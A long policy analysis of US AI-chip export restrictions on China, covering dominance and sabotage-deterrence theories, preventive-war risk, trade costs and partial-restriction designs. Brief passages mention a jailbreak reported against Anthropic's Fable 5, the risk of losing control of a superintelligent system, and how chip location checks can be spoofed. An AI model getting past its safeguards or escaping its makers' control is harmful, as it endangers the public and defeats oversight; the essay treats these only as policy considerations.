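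If AI could decide who dominates, keeping chips from a rival would be worth much more than a somewhat better military balance, but the rival would have a much stronger reason to stop the leader. Anyone who defends the restrictions on that basis has to accept both consequences.

### How could AI produce a decisive advantage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of dominance. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from conquest. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could remove that protection too, for example by finding the submarines that carry those weapons.

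The usual route to such a lead is AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times faster than a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Faster AI progress would turn a short lead into a large one. Chinese models were only months behind American ones in late 2026, but if progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

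Computing power would also matter more, because every copy of an automated researcher needs chips to run on. A chip shortage does little to stop China from training one good model, but it would limit how many automated researchers China could run. This is the best reason to think that chip restrictions could one day be decisive, although it assumes that the number of researchers is what limits progress.

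Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage from AI. The leap in capability must be very fast, or rivals will build their own systems and keep up. The AI system must also defeat nuclear deterrence, or its owner still cannot safely attack a nuclear power.

### What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The threats range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

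Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. A government also has reason to stop a rival's project, because the rival may dominate everyone if the project succeeds and would put everyone in danger if it lost control of the system. To keep the threats from causing an accidental war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would respond to each kind of project, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

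Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that combines deterrence with non-proliferation and competitiveness. Non-proliferation includes chip controls. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale and inspectors to check where the chips are. The main aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They describe China both as a destination for smuggled chips and as a possible partner, which might track its own chips for the same reason that Russia accepted American help in securing nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Competitiveness includes making chips in the United States and adopting AI in the armed forces.

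This strategy is hard to combine with keeping China as far behind as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to be the only country with capable AI, and they write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If so, chip restrictions that created a large disadvantage would invite the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

The two policies are partly compatible. A country with few AI chips can still have excellent hackers, so the United States could restrict chip exports and remain vulnerable to sabotage. But a threat to sabotage a project deters only a government that values the project. If restrictions left China with little hope of finishing first, it would have little to lose from American retaliation against its data centres. American leaders would then have to threaten something else. The responses that Hendrycks and colleagues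 list include some against targets unrelated to AI, which could turn a dispute over data centres into a much wider conflict.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that neither of two rival countries could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Each government would study the other's progress with growing suspicion and might start a war over a misreading.

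Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Cold War deterrence worked because each side could strike back after an attack, so neither gained by going first. Under MAIM, each side threatens to go first. If a country reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it might also be able to block the attack.

The first objection applies less to covert sabotage, which might need to hit only a few targets. But if sabotage only delays a project, the attacker faces the same decision a few months later, against a rival that is now alert.

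Mazarr instead suggests formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about those projects, and protection for power grids and other essential systems. The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling behind, which it could do without holding China back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing anyone down in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

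### Which country would be more likely to attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Among the cases they consider, an attack to preserve a country's own monopoly on AGI seems more likely than an attack to prevent a rival's monopoly.

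Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It names four things that affect the risk:

- how large and fast leaders expect the shift in power to be
- whether an attack would stop it
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway

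The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think that the first country to get it will keep its lead. They would also have to believe that force could work without starting a general war. That is a lot to believe, but several of these beliefs tend to go together. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly will probably also expect the leading country to stay ahead.

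The finding about monopolies suggests the United States would be the more likely attacker if it had AGI and China was about to catch up. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what the system can do, while a country watching a rival's unfinished project has to guess. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. They think preventive war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

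As in the bargaining example, restrictions that hold China back could then remove an American motive for war. But the motive would return if American leaders came to depend on a monopoly and the restrictions failed.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman are more worried about war, because they assume governments understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the winner could dominate every rival, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it. The few people who controlled it might gain enough power to end democracy in their own country.

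They accept that a race might not carry a serious risk of war if rivals don't realise how important the project is, if the leader keeps it secret, or if rivals believe they could win. Effective chip restrictions would remove the third possibility. A Chinese government a few months behind could try to catch up, but one that saw no chance of catching up would have to accept American dominance or try to prevent it.

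Katzke and Futerman say the United States can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. But chip restrictions could serve either aim, and Chinese officials cannot easily tell which one American leaders have in mind.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) suggests that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but that each would race if it expected the other to. Root also suggests that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

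Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. On war, they add that a race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Secret cyberattacks could also lead a government to enter a confrontation unaware that a rival had broken into its systems. Supporters of a large American lead say they can reduce the third risk, losing control of AI.

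### Would a larger lead leave more time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If making a powerful system safe takes four extra months, a developer six months ahead can do the work and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would finish second and might skip it. If chip restrictions lengthen the American lead, they could give American developers time to do this work and still finish first.

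*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this with a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, while pausing is safer but slower. The pressure to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. A state with a clear lead may prefer to pause if it is worried enough about losing control of AI.

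In the same model, if the leader pauses, the state behind may see its chance and race to overtake, so the leader's caution does not make everyone safe. Pausing together becomes easier when the winner gains less at the loser's expense. Chip restrictions could therefore help by widening the gap between the two states, but they could also hurt by making the states more hostile, which would make losing worse.

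The main objection to Aschenbrenner is that whoever leads may use the extra time to go faster. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would treat safety as an important goal. The Trump administration has instead announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would follow human intentions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief among policymakers that gaining a month in AI development does more for national security than any safety rule.

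A national lead also does not free any single company to slow down. An American developer that pauses for four months may stay ahead of every Chinese company and still lose its customers to another American one. The lead would help only if the government made American companies slow down together, which it has not done while they have been ahead. The government might act differently if it saw superintelligence coming. But export restrictions can at most give it the option of a slowdown, so the safety argument for them depends on whether it would use that option.

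### Would superintelligence overturn nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining state might fight, thinks this whole debate exaggerates what AI could do. In his chapter in a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a nuclear power safe to invade. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that became enormously rich through AI would face the same nuclear deterrent.

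To escape nuclear deterrence, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only about 37 per cent. Real steps are not fully independent, and an attacker could build in some backups, but the rival could also add decoys and hide its weapons better. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, because a rival could send more missiles than it could stop or deliver weapons by other means.

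If Fearon is right, denying China chips brings much less benefit than the talk of dominance implies, and China has much less reason to attack the United States over AI. But Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize smaller territories, and gives the example of China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So there is still an ordinary military case for the restrictions.

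Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead them to attack first. Fearon's argument helps explain why a leader with superintelligence would hesitate to strike, since that leader would need to be almost certain of success. It explains less well why a frightened rival, who might act on a suspicion, would stay calm. Fearon himself expects that even a partial threat to nuclear forces could start an arms race and make crises more dangerous.

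### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

The public evidence suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence, or at least not yet. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of a Chinese race for superintelligence come almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

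The Chinese government's decision to hold back H200 chips is stronger evidence, because it left China short of chips. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably not have accepted that shortage.

On the other side, Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, but that is a company's plan, not the government's. A secret state project is possible, but it would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them.

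If China is not racing, the restrictions are preventing a less urgent danger than some supporters claim, and are also less likely to make Chinese leaders feel that they are about to lose everything. Rendall and colleagues worry that China might feel forced to race if American leaders keep describing a race. They read the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

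### Can a rival see how large the lead is?

China can probably learn a lot about American AI projects. IAPS doubts that the United States can secure them well enough to stop China from following their technical progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that trying to do so would drive away much of the talent that American companies rely on. Satellites can also photograph large data centres.

Governments can detect an AI project more easily than they can tell how advanced it is. Even the satellite estimate of computing power at Huawei's Horinger site had a wide range, and satellite images show nothing about the models inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this uncertainty is a serious weakness in MAIM, which depends on each country knowing how close the other is to superintelligence. A government that misjudges its rival's progress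 could sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Researchers disagree about whether faster AI progress would reduce the danger. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Chip restrictions may prolong that period if they slow Chinese developers and encourage both sides to hide their work. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

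### How long does a lead last?

AI leads have been short so far. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems once fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Such gaps can shrink because a test has become too easy for both sides, but the more recent estimates also put China close behind.

These figures come from a period when people still directed most AI research, and a lead could last longer if AI took over that work. For the economy, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes between temporary gains from being first and advantages that reinforce themselves. A lead in AI research would reinforce itself if each model helped build the next one faster than rivals could copy it.

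Chips could then be the most lasting part of the lead. A spy who steals a model or a research idea can remove years of advantage in a day, but the rival still needs computing power to use either. That makes chip restrictions more useful than secrecy for a government that wants to stay ahead. It also gives a rival that fears a permanent American lead good reason to see the restrictions as part of the threat.

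## What does restricting trade cost, and would selling be safer?

The restrictions have cost American chip companies billions of dollars in some years, but the AI boom has replaced most of the lost sales. A war over Taiwan could cost the world more than $10 trillion in its first year, so even a tiny effect on the risk of war would outweigh the lost trade, whether the restrictions lower that risk or raise it.

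### How much have American companies lost?

Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, were about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. They had grown despite the restrictions because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export one of those chips, the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also could not deliver $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its equivalent chip.

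Companies took those write-downs because the change was sudden. A company that expects a ban does not build stock for the market it will lose. The damage also outlasted the ban. The US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October, after Chinese officials began discouraging purchases.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or 2 per cent. Total revenue had grown by $19.6 billion since the previous quarter, eight times the value of those sales.

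Equipment makers depend more on China, and their sales there rose at first under the restrictions. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2024. Its share of revenue at Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, rose from 28 to 37 per cent over about the same period. Chinese factories bought older kinds of machine that remained legal, and stockpiled some in case the rules tightened.

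Toolmakers lost sales of more advanced machines. Lam Research, another American firm, estimated in October 2022 that the first rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In October 2025 Applied Materials expected to lose $600 million over the following year because the United States had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries, but the government soon suspended the extension. The larger loss may come later, if Chinese factories use up their stockpiles and then buy from Chinese toolmakers.

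### What is a lost sale worth during a chip shortage?

Lost revenue is a poor measure of what a company loses, because it ignores the production costs the company avoids and any sale it makes to another customer instead. Suppose a Chinese customer would pay $25,000 for a chip. If Nvidia has spare capacity and keeps about 75 per cent of the price after production costs, losing the sale costs it nearly $19,000. If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone and another customer will pay $24,000 for the same chip, it loses only $1,000.

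In 2026 Nvidia was much closer to the second case. It expected revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after October with no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, but revenue per week would still grow by about 4 per cent. Nvidia had also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests it expected to sell nearly everything its suppliers could make.

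Other customers gain from the chips that China doesn't buy. The US government recognised this in January 2026, when it required exporters to certify that no H200 sale to China would delay an American order. For the US economy, Nvidia's loss is therefore partly offset by the gain to American cloud companies that would otherwise have waited longer or paid more.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are an exception. Someone has already paid to make them, and at roughly $25,000 each they are worth about $15 billion. Other customers may not want that many older chips, since Nvidia now ships Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer. But the US government is willing to let the H200s into China, so any loss on them would come from Chinese policy.

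The shortage may not last, and the restrictions could cost more if demand for AI fell. Nvidia would still have its large supply commitments and would need its Chinese customers much more. By then, some of them might have moved their software to Huawei's chips and have little reason to return.

### Do the restrictions weaken American research?

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares lost a total of $130 billion in value, and their profitability, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers, including those not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced these customers with partners in the United States or friendly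 countries.

A share price reflects all the future profits investors expect, so the $130 billion loss corresponds to about $10 billion a year at an annual return of 8 per cent. The study also covers many kinds of goods besides AI chips.

Lower profits could lead companies to spend less on research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024) found no harm to innovation across thirty leading chip firms. This is reassuring about the first years of the restrictions, but research takes a long time to produce results. The AI boom was also raising many of these firms' revenue, and they might have spent even more on research with full access to China.

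Earlier forecasts were much gloomier. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American semiconductor companies 37 per cent of their revenue and force deep cuts in research. The US government has never imposed such a ban. Its restrictions allow most trade in ordinary chips, so their modest effects don't prove the forecast wrong.

Nvidia is not short of money for research. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. If it had earned more in China, it would probably have returned more. Equipment makers have a stronger case that Chinese sales pay for their research, because they get a far larger share of their revenue from China. But many supporters of the restrictions want to keep equipment from China more than anything else, and Ben Thompson,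 who would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, agrees with them about equipment.

### What have other countries lost?

The November 2026 rule hit a different business, data centres in South-East Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is about 11 per cent of what Nvidia earned in its latest quarter. The final loss could be smaller, because some delayed contracts may go ahead once operators have licences.

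*Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia's halt on server shipments to four South-East Asian countries applies to Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that customers in the region will not get servers they had already ordered from Dell and Supermicro, and that banks have paused lending to related projects. Under the US government's transition period, shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive.

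Local operators are more exposed than Nvidia. Nvidia can send an undelivered chip to a customer in Texas, but a Malaysian company cannot move a half-built data centre and still has to pay interest on its loans. Malaysia has nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment. If a tenth of it stood idle for a year, investors who would otherwise have earned 8 per cent would lose about $800 million. That is small compared with Nvidia's revenue but serious for the companies involved.

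American cloud companies could even gain. Their data centres in these countries can still receive advanced chips without the new country licence if the exporter files reports, so they may win non-Chinese customers from local operators who are waiting for approval. Officials in the region could reasonably suspect a commercial motive, even if the US government only wanted to stop smuggling.

The rule also affects companies that have nothing to do with AI data centres. US rules presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the designer has American approval or the manufacturer can show that they are not. Morrison Foerster notes that chip factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show this. A small firm that designs an advanced chip for some other purpose may therefore face delays and legal costs.

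Some of the rental business may survive. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. The overseas data centres would then lose training contracts but keep serving users.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A US restriction once cut off allied users of two AI models overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models had the same underlying abilities, but Anthropic had given Fable 5 more safeguards so that it could offer it to the public. The order also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

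Officials cited national security but gave no details in their letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process.

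Allies lost access along with everyone else. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that the order affected Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. The order also reportedly affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

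The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. European Union officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the US government but received no commitment, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. At a G7 meeting that week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the limits a "bad thing" and the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reported.

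The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

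The direct economic cost to allies was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that, apart from some cyber-defence work, most tasks in the European economy didn't need Anthropic's best models. Businesses could switch to GPT-5.5 or to open-weight models that were only months behind.

The loss of trust may matter more. Fortune (2026) reported that the order confirmed a European fear that the United States had a "kill switch" for foreign users of its AI. The order also renewed calls for Europe to control its own models and data centres. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the order helped AI developers elsewhere, particularly in Asia, and that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did. So the order, which was aimed at hostile users, may have made Chinese AI more attractive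 in friendly countries. Allies may react differently to the chip restrictions, which are much less targeted at them and leave most of them free to buy.

### Would selling chips make the United States safer?

Nvidia and others who favour selling say it would serve American security as well as American business. They argue that Chinese sales pay for American research, but this argument is weak for Nvidia while it returns three times its operating expenses to shareholders. They also want to keep Chinese developers on American software and deprive Huawei of customers.

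The software argument concerns CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools for its chips. Developers who have written programs for CUDA have to rewrite and retest much of that work to use Huawei's chips, so those who start with Nvidia tend to stay. Open-weight models that Chinese companies design for Nvidia's chips also give users in other countries a reason to buy Nvidia, but if those companies switch to Huawei, their models may help Huawei win customers abroad.

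This would be a commercial loss for the United States, but its importance for security is less certain. China's dependence gives the United States leverage only if the United States might cut off the supply, and Chinese officials who believe it might do so have a reason to avoid becoming dependent. The US government showed how quickly this could happen when it banned the H20 in April 2025. Chips already sold also keep working after a ban, so a threat to stop sales puts only future growth at risk.

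In 2026 Huawei was short of memory and manufacturing capacity, and could probably have sold every AI chip it made. The argument about Huawei wrongly assumes that it was short of customers. If Chinese companies bought another 600,000 H200s, they would gain computing power equal to about two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output, and Huawei might not lose any sales. It might have to lower its prices, which would leave it less to spend on research. But competition from Nvidia would hurt it much more in the late 2020s, if Chinese factories can make enough advanced memory by then.

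### Did China take the chips and still build its own?

Many supporters of the restrictions predicted that the Chinese government would let companies buy American chips for as long as it needed them, while continuing to build up Huawei. Supporters of selling expected these purchases to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The record since January 2026 doesn't fit either prediction well.

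Chinese companies received far fewer H200s than the United States was willing to sell. At around $25,000 each, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would pay for about 96,000 chips, less than a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. The Chinese government held the rest back to protect the domestic industry. As long as it does this, American sales can't make China very dependent on American chips or add much to its computing power.

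The American offer is still useful to China, because Chinese officials can decide when to accept it. They can refuse H200s while Huawei makes enough chips and admit them when it doesn't. Huawei may soon fall short, since Epoch AI expected its stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. If officials then released the chips in Hong Kong, China would gain computing power when it was short, and Huawei would lose few customers. The sales would therefore create little of the dependence on American chips that supporters of selling hope for.

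Selling might also calm relations by weakening China's complaint that the United States wants to hold it back, but there is little sign of this so far. In November 2026, while the H200 offer was still open, the Chinese government responded to the remote-access rule by accusing the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. A longer, more predictable period of sales might have a different effect, but the United States has not tried one since 2022.

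### What would a war over Taiwan cost?

The most widely used estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan come from Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company. In February 2026 it estimated that a war there between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output, though it judged that war did not appear imminent (Insurance Journal, 2026). Two years earlier, it had estimated $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade (MUFG, *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait*, 2024).

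In the first year of a war, output would fall by 40 per cent in Taiwan, 23 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in China and 6.6 per cent in the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. The American economy is roughly $31 trillion, so the US loss would be about $2 trillion.

These figures come from a model of a war that has not happened, so they could easily be wrong by a few trillion dollars. They include one year of lost output but not the deaths, and a nuclear war would be far worse.

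### How large a change in risk would justify the cost?

Suppose the restrictions cost L a year and a war would cost W. They pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of war by at least:

break-even reduction = L ÷ W

An illustrative value for L is $50 billion, which is generous. Jensen Huang thought the Chinese market could be worth that much to Nvidia in 2025 if the company could sell competitive products there. If W is $10 trillion, the break-even reduction is 0.5 percentage points. With Bloomberg's newer estimate of W, it is 0.47 points. The table shows the results for other figures.

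| Yearly cost of the restrictions | War that costs the world $10 trillion | Blockade that costs the world $5 trillion | War that costs the US $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |
| $10 billion | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| $50 billion | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2.5 points |

The true loss is probably well below $50 billion, because that figure is revenue. Sales of $50 billion would bring in about $33 billion of profit at Nvidia's operating margin of about 67 per cent for the quarter to October 2026. The loss is smaller still during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell most of those chips to other buyers. But Nvidia's sales don't include the losses of equipment makers and South-East Asian data centres, or the damage from Chinese limits on minerals.

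The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The first two columns of results compare a cost that falls mainly on American companies with the losses from a war that would hurt the whole world. Anyone who cares only about the American economy should use the last column, where the restrictions have to prevent five times as much risk. If China's losses in a war are counted, then what the restrictions cost Chinese companies and their customers in peacetime should be counted too.

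Cutting the yearly chance of war by half a point, from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, would cut the chance of at least one war in ten years by about four points, from about 18 per cent to about 14 per cent. The restrictions could also pay for themselves by making a war less destructive. If the yearly chance stayed at 2 per cent, they would have to cut the cost of a war by a quarter to be worth $50 billion a year.

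If the restrictions make war more likely, the same calculation counts against them. Raising the yearly chance of war by half a percentage point would add $50 billion a year in expected losses to the $50 billion of lost trade. Selling chips to China would then make sense even at no profit. A government can therefore learn from this comparison that the effect on war matters more than the trade, but not whether to restrict or sell.

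No one can measure an effect this small. Suppose restrictions lower the yearly chance of war from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Even if researchers could observe many otherwise identical worlds, half with restrictions and half without, they would need about 10,800 years of observations under each policy to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. In reality, there have been four years of chip restrictions and no war, which we would expect at either rate.

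## Can restrictions be designed or traded away to lower the risk?

Nobody can measure how much the chip restrictions change the risk of war, but a government can still look for versions that keep most of the military benefit and alarm China less. It could allow sales of some chips and block others, require limits built into the chips, or offer access in return for promises about how China develops and uses AI.

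### What lies between a ban and open sale?

The table compares five partial restrictions. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Chinese military capacity | Trade | Escalation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling older chips | Better models from civilian suppliers, though still behind American ones | Some sales return, if China accepts the chips | Weakens the complaint of containment |
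| Capping quantities | Limits very large uses, but not small military orders | Sales up to the cap | Both sides can predict the gap |
| Restricting equipment but not chips | More computing power now, less home production later | Chip sales return, while toolmakers still lose | China has more to lose in a war over Taiwan but stays dependent |
| Licensing rented computing power | Suppliers can screen users and cut them off | Keeps some rental income | A sudden cut-off could alarm China in a crisis |
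| Chips that report their location | Makes smuggling harder | Could allow freer sales to third countries | China may suspect a hidden off switch |

The effect of allowing sales of older chips depends heavily on how officials define "older". The January 2026 rule uses a fixed limit of 21,000 TPP, about half the performance of a Blackwell chip. If the best chip's speed doubled every two years, the limit would equal a quarter of that speed in two years and an eighth in four, so the restriction would tighten without any change in the rule. A limit set two generations behind the best chip would keep the gap steadier, which would give Chinese leaders less reason to fear decline. But the companies that supply models to the PLA would also get better chips each time the limit moved.

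A cap controls the balance more directly. Epoch AI estimates that the United States had 8.5 times as much computing power as China at the end of 2025. If the United States got 78 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output and China got only Huawei's, the ratio would rise to about 12. If American companies also sold China about 1.2 million H200s that year, worth some $30 billion, the ratio would stay at 8.5. The existing cap instead limits China to half as many of each product as American customers have received, so the total depends on which chips Americans bought.

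Restricting equipment but not chips would give China the most computing power in the short run, because Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they could afford. It would also restore some of China's dependence on Taiwan's factories, and Ben Thompson thinks that dependence deters an attack. American toolmakers would bear most of the cost, and some of them earn more than a third of their revenue in China. Chinese leaders would probably still object, because China could not buy the machines to make chips and would depend on its rival to keep selling them.

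Rented computing power is the easiest kind to take back because a cloud company can end a service in minutes, whereas a chip keeps working for whoever holds it. Cloud companies also record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes in a review of twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Officials could license a Chinese online shop to rent 10,000 chips and check the billing records later.

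If one cloud company refuses a customer, the customer can split its work among several others. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering the licence requirement for remote access, as long as none of the centres had other Chinese customers. Chinese leaders may also fear losing all their rented computing power at the start of a crisis, so they are unlikely to let important work depend on it.

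### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location reporting is meant to stop smuggling without blocking lawful sales. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute.

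The best-developed method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. The server sends a coded challenge, and the chip responds using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the response but not speed up the signal, so a response that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

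The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device near the server can then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem. They assume that the cheater may be a government, which has far better laboratories than a smuggler. Even a correct answer does not reveal who is using the chip. A company in Shanghai can train a model on a chip that correctly reports that it is in Malaysia.

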